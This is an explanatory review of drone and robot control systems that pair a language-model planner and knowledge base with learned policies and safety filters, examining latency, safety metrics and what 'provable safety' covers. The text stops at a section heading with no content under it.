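# Language-model planners with a knowledge base for robot and drone control: where the safety guarantees come from

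## What are these hybrid systems, and why are they built?

Some robots and drones use a hybrid of two controllers. The upper one is a large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and it chooses what the machine should do next. The lower one is much faster and turns that choice into motor commands. It is often a neural network too, trained by trial and error. Researchers combine the two because each is good at something the other does badly. Many designs also give the language model a store of expert knowledge and add a safety check on the output. It is harder to establish whether the resulting system is safe, and in what sense, than whether it works.

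### One drone chasing another

In *SAGE-LLM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that had to intercept a second drone. Tasks like this, where one side tries to catch the other and the other tries to get away, are called pursuit-evasion games. Five large spheres were between the drones, in an arrangement the pursuer had never flown through, and the target flew straight at constant speed. In other tests, the researchers let the target dodge, moved the spheres around, changed their number to three or eight, and mixed in cylinders.

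Many times a second, the pursuer's onboard computer reads its sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors. This cycle, called the control loop, has to be fast because a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre every tenth of a second.

Reinforcement learning is one way to produce the rule that turns readings into commands. A designer defines a reward, such as points for approaching the target and a deduction for hitting something. A neural network then repeatedly tries commands in a simulator, and the training algorithm adjusts it to favor commands that earned more points. The trained network is called a learned policy, and it is "pure" when nothing else plans for it or filters its commands.

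The language model receives a description of the scene, in words or images, and picks a goal, a skill or a rule, such as going round the nearest sphere on the left and then resuming the chase. It leaves the motor commands to another controller. A language model in this role is called a language-model planner. It often has a knowledge base, which is a store of domain facts, rules or past experience available while it runs. Software searches the store for entries that fit the situation and adds them to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *AerialClaw* (2026), an open-source framework for drone agents, the prompt at each step contains the mission, the available skills, a summary of what the sensors detect and some retrieved past experiences.

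The last component is usually a safety filter. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as a component that checks each command at the speed of the control loop and changes it as little as necessary to meet a safety condition. The filter leaves a safe command unchanged, but if a command would send the drone into a sphere, it adjusts the command to steer the drone away. It repeats this calculation several hundred times a second. Zhao and colleagues' system, SAGE-LLM, has a version of every part, though its safety check applies to the planner's instruction rather than the final motor command.

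### What each part lacks

Learned policies do best in conditions like the ones they trained in. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a racing policy coped with randomly placed obstacles but failed on racetrack layouts that were new to it. In *ClearNav* (2026), the baseline policy, trained by differentiating through a physics simulator (a method related to reinforcement learning), reached about 99% success and 1% collisions on new scenes of the kind it trained on. On a wider suite of 18 scenarios, with other obstacle counts, speeds and clusterings, success fell to 90.3% and collisions rose to 8.2%. A better training recipe recovered most of the loss, with 97.1% success and 2.9% collisions, so the size of the drop depends a lot on the training method. The drop can also be much larger. The policy in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter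 with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained only among static obstacles, and it succeeded in 64% of 100 simulated trials with dense moving ones. In a much milder test, the same policy completed all 10 real flights against an obstacle drifting at half a metre per second.

Safe behaviour may carry over to new tasks less well than skill does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignores safety. In one experiment, the task was to fly a simulated quadcopter to a given spot, and the safe teacher avoided high-risk regions on the way. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. They also prove that, for a simple class of linear control problems, the best controller in many cases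 changes more sharply from task to task when it must also withstand disturbances. Sharper changes make it harder to learn from examples which controller suits which task. Because the networks learned by imitation, it is only a reasonable guess that reinforcement learning has the same problem.

The reward is also a problem because it is a single number, and a policy can sometimes raise it by catching more targets while also causing more collisions. Zhao and colleagues ran a standard algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) with no safety term. It caught the target in 92% of flights and broke the safety rule in 48%. When they added a collision penalty to the reward, catches fell to 56%, but 40% of flights still had a violation. *MSMAR-RL* (2025), an earlier pursuit method from some of the same researchers, says that existing reinforcement-learning methods often fail to balance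 safety and reward.

A language model has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must fetch a mug from the kitchen and rinse it first if it is dirty. A pure reinforcement-learning agent struggles with this task because the only reward comes at the end of a long chain of actions. A language model can break the job into sensible steps straight away, but it has no information about how many small movements it takes to cross the hallway, and it cannot recover from a failed grasp.

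The language model is also slow. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), the median decision took between 0.65 and 3.05 seconds with hosted models, and between 14.5 and 35.3 seconds with models on a consumer laptop. Hardware small enough to fly may not solve this. On the embedded board in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the fastest generative model needed about four seconds per decision. A few seconds may be fine for a decision like "search the north field first", but it is too long for an interception.

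Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, show the practical effect of this delay. They let ten models make all the decisions for a drone, with only a simple rule-based controller underneath. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall record in simulation and took 3.5 seconds per step. It successfully followed a visible moving target in 55% of simulated runs, where the targets moved at 0.3 metres per second or less, but in none of five real flights. A small model that they had fine-tuned for flying took 0.6 seconds per step and followed the target in three of five real flights. Five flights is a tiny sample, but the results are consistent with delay being the cause, since the video and command links add their own delay to every step and the slow models had no time to spare.

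The language model can be made faster to some extent. *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) reports a trained small model that needs roughly a tenth of a second per flight command, compared with about two seconds for the original. But a model like this may become closer to a learned policy and lose the breadth that made a language model attractive. Park and colleagues report one such case, in which fine-tuning raised the small model's success as a pilot from 0% to 31% in simulation, while its success as a commander giving orders to four drones fell from 33% to 3%.

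Language models can also produce different plans from the same prompt, because they normally pick their words with some randomness. Six participants in the user study in *SHRIMP* (2026), which had people instruct a robot in plain language, reported that a prompt close to one that had just worked would fail, sometimes because the new plan put the movements in a different order. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory for language models that involved no robots, six repeated runs at the zero setting gave between 1,199 and 1,212 correct answers out of 1,540. Even this small spread means that nobody can write down in advance what a hosted model will output, which makes it harder to prove anything about the machine it controls.

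Language models are also unreliable at predicting physical motion. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on predicting the next position and attitude of real light aircraft, using 708 recorded flight segments. In its closer comparison, the language models had an average error of roughly 11 to 14, against 7 for a specialised forecasting network. The gap widened in climb and approach, when altitude, speed and configuration change together. The models tested date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Still, it would be odd to use a language model to extrapolate a flight path when a small dedicated network does it more accurately and with far less computation.

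Classical safety methods have neither the randomness nor the vague physics of language models. A typical safety filter uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from danger and limits how fast that margin may shrink. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical versions implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) adds that a real robot has to infer the shapes, positions and velocities of obstacles from its own sensors. If an obstacle is missing from a drone's map, the filter will calculate a safe margin and let the drone fly into the obstacle.

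One approach is to keep the robot out of any region it has not yet explored. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) presents a filter that does this and also keeps the robot away from mapped obstacles. A quadrotor with this filter made several indoor flights without touching an obstacle. A pursuer with this filter can lose its target, however, if the target flies somewhere the pursuer has not looked.

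These weaknesses differ enough that combining the parts makes sense. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, compares the usual arrangement to a brain with a slow cerebrum for deliberation and a quick cerebellum for reaction. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) describe it in control-engineering terms, with the language model adjusting goals and limits every few seconds or minutes and a fast inner loop with proven properties keeping the machine stable in between. However, a hybrid can inherit a weakness as easily as it covers one; for example, putting a language model above a filter with a bad map does not improve the filter.

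### Safe steps, clean flights and guarantees

Papers on these systems report safety in percentages that do not all measure the same thing. Zhao and colleagues use three measures. An episode is one whole flight, and a time step is one tick of the simulation.

- Success rate: the number of episodes in which the drone completes its task, divided by the number of all episodes.
- Safe rate: 1 minus the number of time steps with a safety violation divided by the number of all time steps.
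- Zero-danger rate: the number of episodes without a single violation, divided by the number of all episodes.

SAGE-LLM scored 90%, 99.73% and 92% on these measures in the test where the target flies straight. So 99.73% of time steps were safe, but 8% of flights contained a violation. The unsafe 0.27% of steps all fell within that 8% of flights and, if the flights were of similar length, made up around 3.4% of the time in them. The share of flights with a violation matters more to a passenger or someone standing underneath, because one collision can hurt them even if every other time step is safe.

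The two safety measures can rank methods in opposite orders. One baseline in the same test, a primal-dual method, treats safety as a constraint that training has to satisfy. Its safe rate was 97.52%, compared with 90.57% for plain DDPG. However, only 48% of its flights were clean, compared with 52% for DDPG. It had slightly more flights that weren't clean, but it spent much less time in danger during each of them.

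A high success rate here does not mean that the drone flew safely. DDPG caught its target in 92% of flights and broke the safety rule in 48%. Those figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of its flights must have counted as successes despite breaking the rule.

Zhao and colleagues do not state how many episodes they ran. Every success and zero-danger percentage in this test is even, which would fit 50 flights per method. If this inference is right, the 92% represents 46 clean flights out of 50.

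A guarantee, by contrast, is a statement proved from listed assumptions. For example, a proof might show that a drone never leaves the safe set (the states in which it meets its safety requirement) if it starts inside that set, the obstacle positions it uses are correct, and its motors can deliver every command the filter sends. The guarantee covers every flight that meets these conditions, including untested ones, whereas a measured violation rate is only a rough estimate for flights like those in the test. Even if all 50 flights in a test are free of violations, the true violation rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

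However, a guarantee gives no assurance in a flight where one of its assumptions fails, and it may not cover other things people want. For example, a drone meant to catch someone would be perfectly safe if it hovered in a corner forever, but it would fail at its task.

SAGE-LLM claims "provable safety certification" for the language model's outputs and also reports violations in 8% of flights. These claims can both be true if the theorem covers only part of the system, or if its assumptions failed in those flights. But they cannot both describe the safety of the whole drone, and a reader who sees only the word "provable" will get the wrong idea of how safe the drone is.

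### Where the idea came from

The basic arrangement dates from 2022, when two systems used language models to direct a robot's existing skills. In SayCan, as Du and Chan describe it, the language model proposed steps and a learned value function filtered them, so that the robot attempted only skills feasible in its situation. In Code as Policies, the language model wrote programs for the robot to run, according to *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026). Language models have since become good enough to fly a drone directly from its camera images, at least slowly. Du and Chan find that gains in capability have often come with weaker formal assurances of safety.

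## How does the language model enter the control loop?

SayCan's language model chose from a list of skills the robot already had. Many later designs keep this arrangement. In others, the model may set a destination or a safety limit for a controller that does the rest, control the robot directly when an obstacle appears, or help only while the lower controller is in training. The model's role determines how much harm a wrong or late answer can do.

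### Five ways to connect the model

A model that chooses among skills sends down only the name of a skill, perhaps with an object or place. The robot can't do anything outside its list of skills, which limits it but lets engineers test each skill separately beforehand. The planner also needs information from the robot, since a skill that sounds sensible may be impossible at that moment. SayCan gets this information from its value function, and AerialClaw gets it from the sensor summary in its prompt.

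A subgoal gives the lower controller more freedom. The model names a place to reach on the way to the final goal, and a learned policy works out the movements. *L2M2* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to direct several learned policies at once. In its hardest test, four units had to cross a large map with complex terrain in the video game StarCraft II.

A translation program turns the state of the game into text that lists the units' coordinates, the obstacles in eight directions, the available moves, the distance to the target and the predicted distance after each possible move. From this text, Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, outputs one move for every unit. Software then checks that the output has the right format and that each move is available. If either check fails, the software sends the prompt again with a description of the error. Each accepted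 move becomes an extra input to that unit's policy, which takes a small step at every tick of the game, while the language model runs less often. Training rewards the policy both for the task itself and for progress on the assigned move.

With waypoints already marked on the map, the system reached the goal in 98.75% of runs, compared with 94.38% for an earlier layered system without a language model and 83.13% for a rule-based planner. Without waypoints, it still succeeded in 68.13% of runs, while the baselines consistently failed. The translation program did some of the route-finding by calculating the distance that would remain after each move. But the routes avoided difficult areas of the map, which suggests that the model did more than pick the move with the shortest remaining distance. The software's second check catches moves that don't exist, but it doesn't stop the model from choosing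 a bad move that is available.

The model can also change the controller's settings without changing the goal. *LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025) does this for a drone that has to land near moving people. The drone's lower controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which optimises a short future trajectory, executes the first step and then repeats the process. Every planned trajectory has to stay inside a region that the controller treats as free space.

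An image-captioning model first describes the camera picture in a short text. Software uses this caption to fetch the three most relevant entries from a knowledge base of obstacle types and safety distances. A language model with between 1 and 3 billion parameters then outputs two values, which are whether the obstacle can move and the minimum safe altitude. The planner uses them to adjust the trajectory and enforce a safety buffer, for example 3 metres around a pedestrian and 5 metres around a vehicle. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the original free region and $\mathcal{B}$ is the unsafe region around the obstacle, the controller has to plan inside a smaller region $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$ that satisfies

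$$\tilde{\mathcal{P}} \subseteq \mathcal{P}, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal{P}} \cap \mathcal{B} = \emptyset.$$

The language model has a very small role here. It is prompted to copy the two values from the retrieved entries and ignore any free text. It never produces a motor command, so it can't make the drone do anything the controller treats as impossible. It can still do damage through the settings, though. When Cai and colleagues removed the knowledge base but kept the language model, the drone landed safely less often than with no language model.

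A fourth option is to let the language model take over when the drone is in danger. Gong and Chang (2025), in *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace*, simulated a drone that collects data from ground equipment in a city. A learned policy normally sets the drone's velocity. When a building, a no-fly zone or another drone is within the drone's 20-metre sensing range, software describes the surroundings in text to the large language model DeepSeek-R1, which sets the velocity instead.

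Gong and Chang give some evidence for this division of labour. A version that used the language model for every decision avoided collisions but often ran low on energy before it had collected all the data. Used alone, the learned policy collected data but had more collisions and broke the residential speed limit more often. The timing of the language model's interventions also mattered. When the researchers called the model at random for 30%, 40% or 50% of decisions during training, the learned policy failed to settle on a good strategy.

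It is less clear whether a finished drone of this kind would carry the language model. Gong and Chang's algorithm calls the model during training, stores its actions alongside the policy's, and uses both to improve the policy. The final output is a policy network. Their discussion suggests that the language model would also intervene during real flights, but the algorithm would make sense without that.

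In the fifth arrangement, the language model is used only during training. In *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (2023), a language model suggested high-level actions to an agent in training, so that the agent didn't have to explore at random. Once trained, the agent no longer needed the language model. The method was tested in simulation and on a real robot. More recently, *A hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning framework with high-level guidance* uses a language model as a slow "Commander" that guides the training of several cooperating agents.

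If the language model is used only during training, the machine runs on a learned policy alone. This avoids the delay and randomness of a language model in operation. But no language model is then available to interpret a scene unlike anything in training, which was a large part of the reason for adding one.

### One cycle of SAGE-LLM

SAGE-LLM, the drone pursuit system, combines several of these arrangements. Zhao and colleagues describe the following cycle.

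1. A language model receives information about the scene, together with entries from the knowledge base, and chooses an instruction from a fixed set. Each instruction stands for a direction of flight and an allowed deviation from it, such as 10 degrees for precise tracking or 60 degrees for an emergency evasion.
2. A mathematical check tests whether any direction within that range would take the drone too close to an obstacle.
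3. If the check finds the instruction safe, the system activates a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which flies the pursuit.
4. If the check finds a hazard, the system activates a different controller for avoidance. A language model drives this controller too, using the planner's avoidance strategy and more entries from the knowledge base.

In SAGE-LLM, a fast learned policy flies the drone when the situation is safe, and control goes back to a language model, which is slower and less predictable, when it is dangerous. Du and Chan's survey recommends the reverse. It says that the language model should never replace the lower controller and that a safety filter should check the model's outputs before the machine acts on them. The published SAGE-LLM cycle also has no check on the avoidance controller's commands.

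A reasonable argument for the design is that a learned policy is least reliable in scenes unlike its training, such as one with an unexpected obstacle, whereas a language model might recognise the obstacle and find a way round it. Gong and Chang give their model control near obstacles for the same reason. However, this argument is only about the quality of the answer, and in an emergency speed also matters. In SAGE-LLM, a hazard requires two answers in a row, one from the planner and one from the avoidance controller.

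In the safe case, Zhao and colleagues state that approval activates the pursuit policy, but they do not specify whether the policy also receives the approved direction. If it doesn't, the policy may fly in a direction that the check did not approve.

### A slow loop above a fast one

Du and Chan give a general mathematical description of a language model above a controller. Their version covers many connected machines, and for one of them it comes down to two equations:

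$$\theta(t_k) = \Lambda\big(D(t_k),\, c(t_k)\big)$$

$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t),\, \hat{x}(t);\, \theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}$$

The first equation describes the slow loop. $\Lambda$ is the language model, $D$ is the data available to it, such as past measurements and event logs, and $c$ is the context, which can include goals in ordinary language. The output $\theta$ is a set of parameters, and $t_k$ is the time of the model's $k$-th answer.

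The second equation is the fast loop. $\kappa$ is the controller, $x$ is the machine's own state, $\hat{x}$ is its estimate of the states of neighbouring machines, and $u$ is the command it sends to the motors. The controller recalculates $u$ every few milliseconds from fresh measurements, but $\theta$ stays fixed until the next answer. Engineers call this a zero-order hold. The gap between two answers is at least as long as the time the model needs to compute one, so

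$$t_{k+1} - t_k \ge \tau_{\text{LLM}}.$$

If the language model takes three seconds to answer and the controller runs 200 times a second, the machine executes 600 commands under each set of parameters. It can keep its balance and correct for wind meanwhile, because neither depends on a new answer.

The parameters can be a target for the controller to follow, a constraint, a gain (how strongly the controller reacts to an error) or a number that selects an operating mode. The description therefore covers three of the five arrangements. A skill is a mode, a subgoal in L2M2 is a target, and the unsafe region in LLM-Land is a constraint. If the language model helps only in training, there is no slow loop during operation, so only the second equation applies.

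The description doesn't fit a language model that takes over in danger. In Gong and Chang's system, DeepSeek-R1 outputs the velocity itself when obstacles are near, replacing $\kappa$. The avoidance controller in SAGE-LLM appears to do the same. A real drone would still have a simple autopilot underneath to keep it level, but no fast loop would steer it away from the obstacle between the model's answers.

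Du and Chan then point out that control engineers have dealt with similar problems for decades, in machines whose sensors, controllers and motors communicate over a network. Messages on a network arrive late, get lost or carry rounded numbers. A language model causes the same three problems:

- The time it takes to answer acts like a transmission delay. When $\theta(t_k)$ takes effect, the measurements behind it are already $\tau_{\text{LLM}}$ old.
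- A failed or timed-out call acts like a lost packet. No new parameters arrive, and the controller continues with the old ones.
- Writing an answer in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time, acts like quantisation, meaning the rounding of a signal to a limited set of values. L2M2's planner can send a unit in one of eight directions but not in a direction between two of them.

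This lets engineers reuse established mathematical methods for finding how much delay a control loop tolerates before it becomes unstable, and for dealing with random packet losses and rounded signals. Du and Chan treat hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers, separately as disturbances of limited size, which requires a stronger assumption about the model.

The analogy has limits even for the three simpler problems. Keeping the last answer after a failed call is harmless if that answer was "stay below 5 metres per second near houses", but it can cause a crash if the answer was "turn left". Retries also mix the categories. When L2M2's software rejects an answer, it asks for another, so an invalid answer turns into a longer delay, with one rejection roughly doubling the waiting time.

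### How old is the answer?

While a drone waits for the model's answer, it flies a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. At 10 metres per second, it flies 5 metres if the answer takes half a second and 30 metres if it takes three seconds, so the answer is already out of date by that distance when it arrives. The controller then uses the answer until the next one arrives. If the model starts each new answer when it finishes the last, the information can be twice as old by then, which puts the drone 10 metres past the point where the scene was captured with the fast model and 60 metres past it with the slow one.

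Some of the error caused by delay is easy to correct. If a target flies straight at constant speed, a few lines of code can work out where it is now from where it was three seconds ago. This correction fails when the target changes its motion. If the target starts accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, it will be $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.6$ metres from its predicted position after half a second and 22.5 metres from it after three seconds. Making the delay six times as long makes the error 36 times as large, so slow answers are a particular problem against an opponent that dodges.

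To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a drone needs enough room for the distance it flies while waiting for the model plus the distance it takes to brake. A drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop. If it waits for the model before braking, it has to notice the obstacle at least 15 metres away when the model takes half a second to answer, and 40 metres away when the model takes three seconds. Gong and Chang's drone flies at up to 10 metres per second and detects obstacles at 20 metres, which leaves one second for an answer at the same braking rate. If another drone approaches head-on at the same speed, the two collide one second after detection unless one of them reacts. Gong and Chang's simulation doesn't test this limit, because their algorithm changes the drone's surroundings only after the model has chosen an action.

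LLM-Land shows how a well-chosen buffer around a pedestrian can allow for some delay. The fastest of its language models took 1.45 seconds on average from sensor data to result. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, less than the 3-metre buffer. With the slowest model, which took 2.25 seconds, the person covers about 3.2 metres, more than the buffer allows.

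In simulation, the drone landed successfully 94% of the time with the fastest model and 60% of the time with the slowest. Cai and colleagues attribute the low figure to late inputs, but delay can't be the whole explanation. A model only 0.06 seconds slower than the fastest succeeded 70% of the time, while one that took 1.89 seconds succeeded 82% of the time. The models also differed in how reliably they produced output in the required format.

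A decision can wait for the language model if the right answer is likely to stay the same until well after the model responds. Examples include which field to search first, which of two distant targets to follow, how much room to give a pedestrian and how fast to fly over houses. The choice of which side to pass a building on can also wait if the drone can see the building from far enough away. Dodging an obstacle that has just appeared, reacting to a target's turn and recovering from a gust can't wait, so they belong in the fast loop, whether that loop is a learned policy, an MPC controller or a safety filter.

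A drone can sometimes stop to give a language model time to respond. Cai and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a fast classifier flags unusual scenes, and the drone then hovers while a slower language model decides whether to switch to a safe fallback trajectory. A delivery or inspection drone can spare a few seconds for a considered decision, although Cai and colleagues criticise the hovering as inefficient.

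A pursuer can't do this without letting its target get away, so the emergency branch of SAGE-LLM is hard to justify on timing alone. Zhao and colleagues list faster computation for real-time use on small onboard computers as future work. For now, the branch has to wait for two answers in a row from the language model. At 10 metres per second and with the same braking, the drone would have to notice a hazard 20 metres away if each answer took half a second, and 70 metres away if each took three seconds.

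## What does the knowledge base add?

Both language models in SAGE-LLM consult a knowledge base. Zhao and colleagues added it because a general-purpose model has common sense but little specialist knowledge of flying and pursuit, so it can suggest a manoeuvre that sounds sensible but that the drone can't physically perform. Fine-tuning the model on drone data could also supply this knowledge, but good data is scarce. A knowledge base is easier to maintain too, because an engineer can read and correct an entry, which is much harder to do with a fact stored in a neural network's weights.

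The knowledge base seems to matter a lot in SAGE-LLM, where the share of successful flights fell from 80% to 55% without it. In general, the benefit depends on where the entries come from and whether the software finds the right one.

### Where the entries come from

Experts can write the knowledge base. *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ELLMER, a system that had a robot arm make coffee and decorate a plate. Its knowledge base is a text file of tested code examples for motions such as pouring, scooping and opening a drawer. When someone says they are tired and would like a hot drink, GPT-4 splits the request into steps, software fetches the examples that fit, and GPT-4 adapts them into a program for the arm.

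To test the retrieval, the researchers generated 80 requests and scored the resulting plans for faithfulness, meaning accuracy and freedom from invented content. GPT-4 scored 0.88 out of 1 when software fetched the relevant examples, and 0.74 in a baseline that put the whole store in the prompt. Both versions had access to every entry, so the gain seems to come from selecting the right ones. A much smaller model, Zephyr-7B, improved only from 0.37 to 0.44. The requests resembled the tasks in the store, so these scores don't show how the system handles requests the store doesn't cover.

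Zhao and colleagues instead built the store from a training scenario with five spheres in a fixed layout and a target that dodged. They trained the competing learned policies in the same scenario, then tested every method in other layouts without further adjustment.

A robot can also extend the store itself by recording what it tried and how well it worked.

In machine learning, a program learns if its performance at a task improves with experience, whether or not any weights change. By this definition, a knowledge base written by experts isn't learned, but one that grows from a robot's own attempts is learned if later attempts go better. Researchers have to measure whether they do, because adding entries can also make a system worse. When a knowledge base is built from a training scenario, a program may extract the entries from recorded flights, in which case the program has learned something.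 If people write the entries after studying the scenario, the knowledge base is expert knowledge about that scenario. The description of SAGE-LLM's experiment fits either case.

SAGE-LLM uses language models without changing their weights, but the policy that controls flight during the pursuit was trained with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues' term "train-free" therefore applies to the language models but not to the system as a whole.

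### How SAGE-LLM searches its store

Ordinary retrieval searches a set of separate passages and returns those closest to the query. Zhao and colleagues argue that this loses the connections between a scene, the threat in it, the right strategy and the control settings that carry it out. They therefore arrange the entries as a graph, a set of items (nodes) joined by links.

A central node represents the overall scene and links to two subgraphs. The strategy subgraph leads in layers from what the drone perceives to what it should do, and the control subgraph leads from types of action to the settings for executing them. For example, the strategy subgraph might lead from "obstacle close on the left" to "break right", and the control subgraph from "break right" to a turning angle. Other links join nodes in the same layer that mean roughly the same thing.

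The search starts at the top and works down layer by layer, with a separate part of the query for each layer. It scores how well a node $n$ matches its part of the query, $q$, with

$$\Phi(n,q) = w \cos(z_n, z_q) + (1-w)\, I(n,q).$$

Here $z_n$ and $z_q$ are embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar embeddings. $I$ is 1 if the query matches the node exactly or appears in its list of synonyms, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts.

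Suppose that $w$ is 0.6. A node with a similarity of 0.9 but no synonym match scores $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. A node with a similarity of 0.7 and a match scores $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82$, so it ranks higher. The synonym match can prevent a dangerous mistake, because "obstacle on the left" and "obstacle on the right" often have similar embeddings but call for opposite manoeuvres. But if $w$ is 0.9, the scores are 0.81 and 0.73, and the node without a match ranks higher.

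The search then looks for the path through the layers with the highest total

$$J = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\big(\Phi(n^{(l)}, q_l) + \epsilon\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined when a score is zero. Leaving $\epsilon$ aside, a path that scores 0.82 and then 0.30 has a total of $\log 0.82 + \log 0.30 \approx -1.40$. A path that scores 0.60 twice has a total of about $-1.02$ and wins.

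Adding the plain scores would give the same winner here, 1.20 against 1.12. If the first path's 0.82 rose to 0.95, that path would win on the plain sum, 1.25 against 1.20, but still lose on the sum of logarithms, with a total of about $-1.26$. One weak layer can therefore make a path lose even if it matches very well elsewhere. This makes sense for a drone, because an excellent strategy is no use with control settings meant for a different manoeuvre.

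The path can only follow existing links, which also stops the search from combining unrelated entries. However, the formula has no minimum score, so it returns the highest-scoring path in the graph even if that path is a poor match for the situation.

### Stores that grow from experience

*End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested a store of past plans in FRAMe, a system that plans routes for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. The operator provides a map with no-fly zones and states a preference in plain language, such as staying as far as possible from hazards. A language model then writes a list of waypoints.

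A component called the coach reviews the route. Geometric software first checks that the route connects the right two points, stays inside the permitted airspace and avoids every no-fly zone. Then a model that can read images judges from a drawing whether the route fits the preference. The system can store the route with these reviews and any operator comments.

For a new request, FRAMe searches only past plans with the same map, start and destination. It retrieves the two whose preferences are closest to the new request's preferences, as measured by their embeddings. This prevents it from using plans made for a different map, but the knowledge base can't help when no past plan matches all three.

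The researchers used simulated routes around Dallas–Fort Worth with two, four or seven no-fly zones. They filled the store from 150 warm-up runs, keeping only valid routes, and then froze it for the test. The shares of valid routes for three of the language models were:

| Language model | Alone | With stored plans | With stored plans and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 79.1% | 88.9% |
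| o4-mini | 84.4% | 88.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 87.1% | 93.8% |

A fourth model, GPT-5.4, rose from 37.3% alone to 55.6% with both additions.

Stored plans alone added about 4 percentage points for two of the models and slightly hurt o3-mini's performance, a drop Tabrizian and colleagues attribute to misleading examples. The gains are modest given that every stored route was valid for the same map, so the planner could have produced a valid route by copying one. The warm-up runs used a neutral preference, so the planner may have changed the retrieved routes to suit the new preference and pushed some of them into a no-fly zone.

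It isn't clear how the coach helped. Tabrizian and colleagues mention revisions prompted by the coach, but their published algorithm runs the coach's review after the route is finished and returns the route unchanged.

A classical search algorithm called A\* found a valid route every time because it searches only permitted routes. But it does not account for the operator's preferences, and it passed within 1.91 km of hazards on average, while the language models alone kept between 3.9 and 5.0 km away. When the operator asked for the widest possible clearance, using both additions increased o4-mini's clearance from 5.58 to 6.07 km but reduced o3-mini's from 5.88 to 4.52 km.

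SRDrone, the system described in *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), stores corrections instead of whole plans. Its language model writes a behaviour tree, a set of prioritised rules that selects the drone's next action. Engineers usually write these trees by hand.

During the flight, software records the drone's position and heading after each action and turns them into sentences, such as "The drone moved forward by a metre." A language model uses these sentences to judge whether the flight achieved its task. If not, the model looks for faults in single actions, in the logic connecting them and in the plan as a whole. It then writes a correction, using only actions the drone can perform and structures that behaviour trees allow. For example, it might replace a sequence, which stops at the first failed step, with a fallback, which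 tries alternatives until one works. Software saves the correction in the store and retrieves it for similar tasks.

In simulation, SRDrone completed 80% to 92% of tasks across four task types, while the best competing method for each type completed 26% to 52%. A task counted as a success if any of up to five rounds of correction worked, so the success rate on the first try was lower.

Zhang and colleagues then tested four tasks on a real drone, 20 times each, and 77 of the 80 flights succeeded. They used a store already refined in simulation, because trial and error with a real drone could have damaged it or hurt someone. The three failures came from errors in recognising objects. They didn't fly the real drone without the refined store, so the result doesn't show how much the store contributed.

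The quality of such a store also depends on the model that judges the flights, because a missed failure produces no correction. SRDrone detected about 90% of the 176 flights that failed because of the plan itself, compared with 23% for a method that looked only at the final state. Zhang and colleagues describe the stored corrections as validated, but their algorithm adds each one to the store before the revised tree has been flown.

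SafeGPT shows the difference between storing experience for a language model and using it to train a policy. *Hallucination-Aware Generative Pretrained Transformer for Cooperative Aerial Mobility Control* (Ahn, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests it in a simulation of ten delivery drones. Language models assign the drones to parts of a city and plan their routes, and a module trained by reinforcement learning replaces any proposal that breaks a rule, such as one that would drain a drone's battery or visit a customer twice.

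The system keeps two logs, called replay buffers. One contains states, actions and rewards, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights of the override module. The other contains the language models' proposals and a note of whether the module overrode them. The language models can refer to this log when they plan, but their weights stay the same.

SafeGPT completed 100% of deliveries, compared with 98% for language models without the override module, and average battery use fell from 76.4% to 61.1%. But those language models also had a replay buffer, so the battery saving is evidence of the override module's effect and provides very little evidence about the memory.

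### How a store fails

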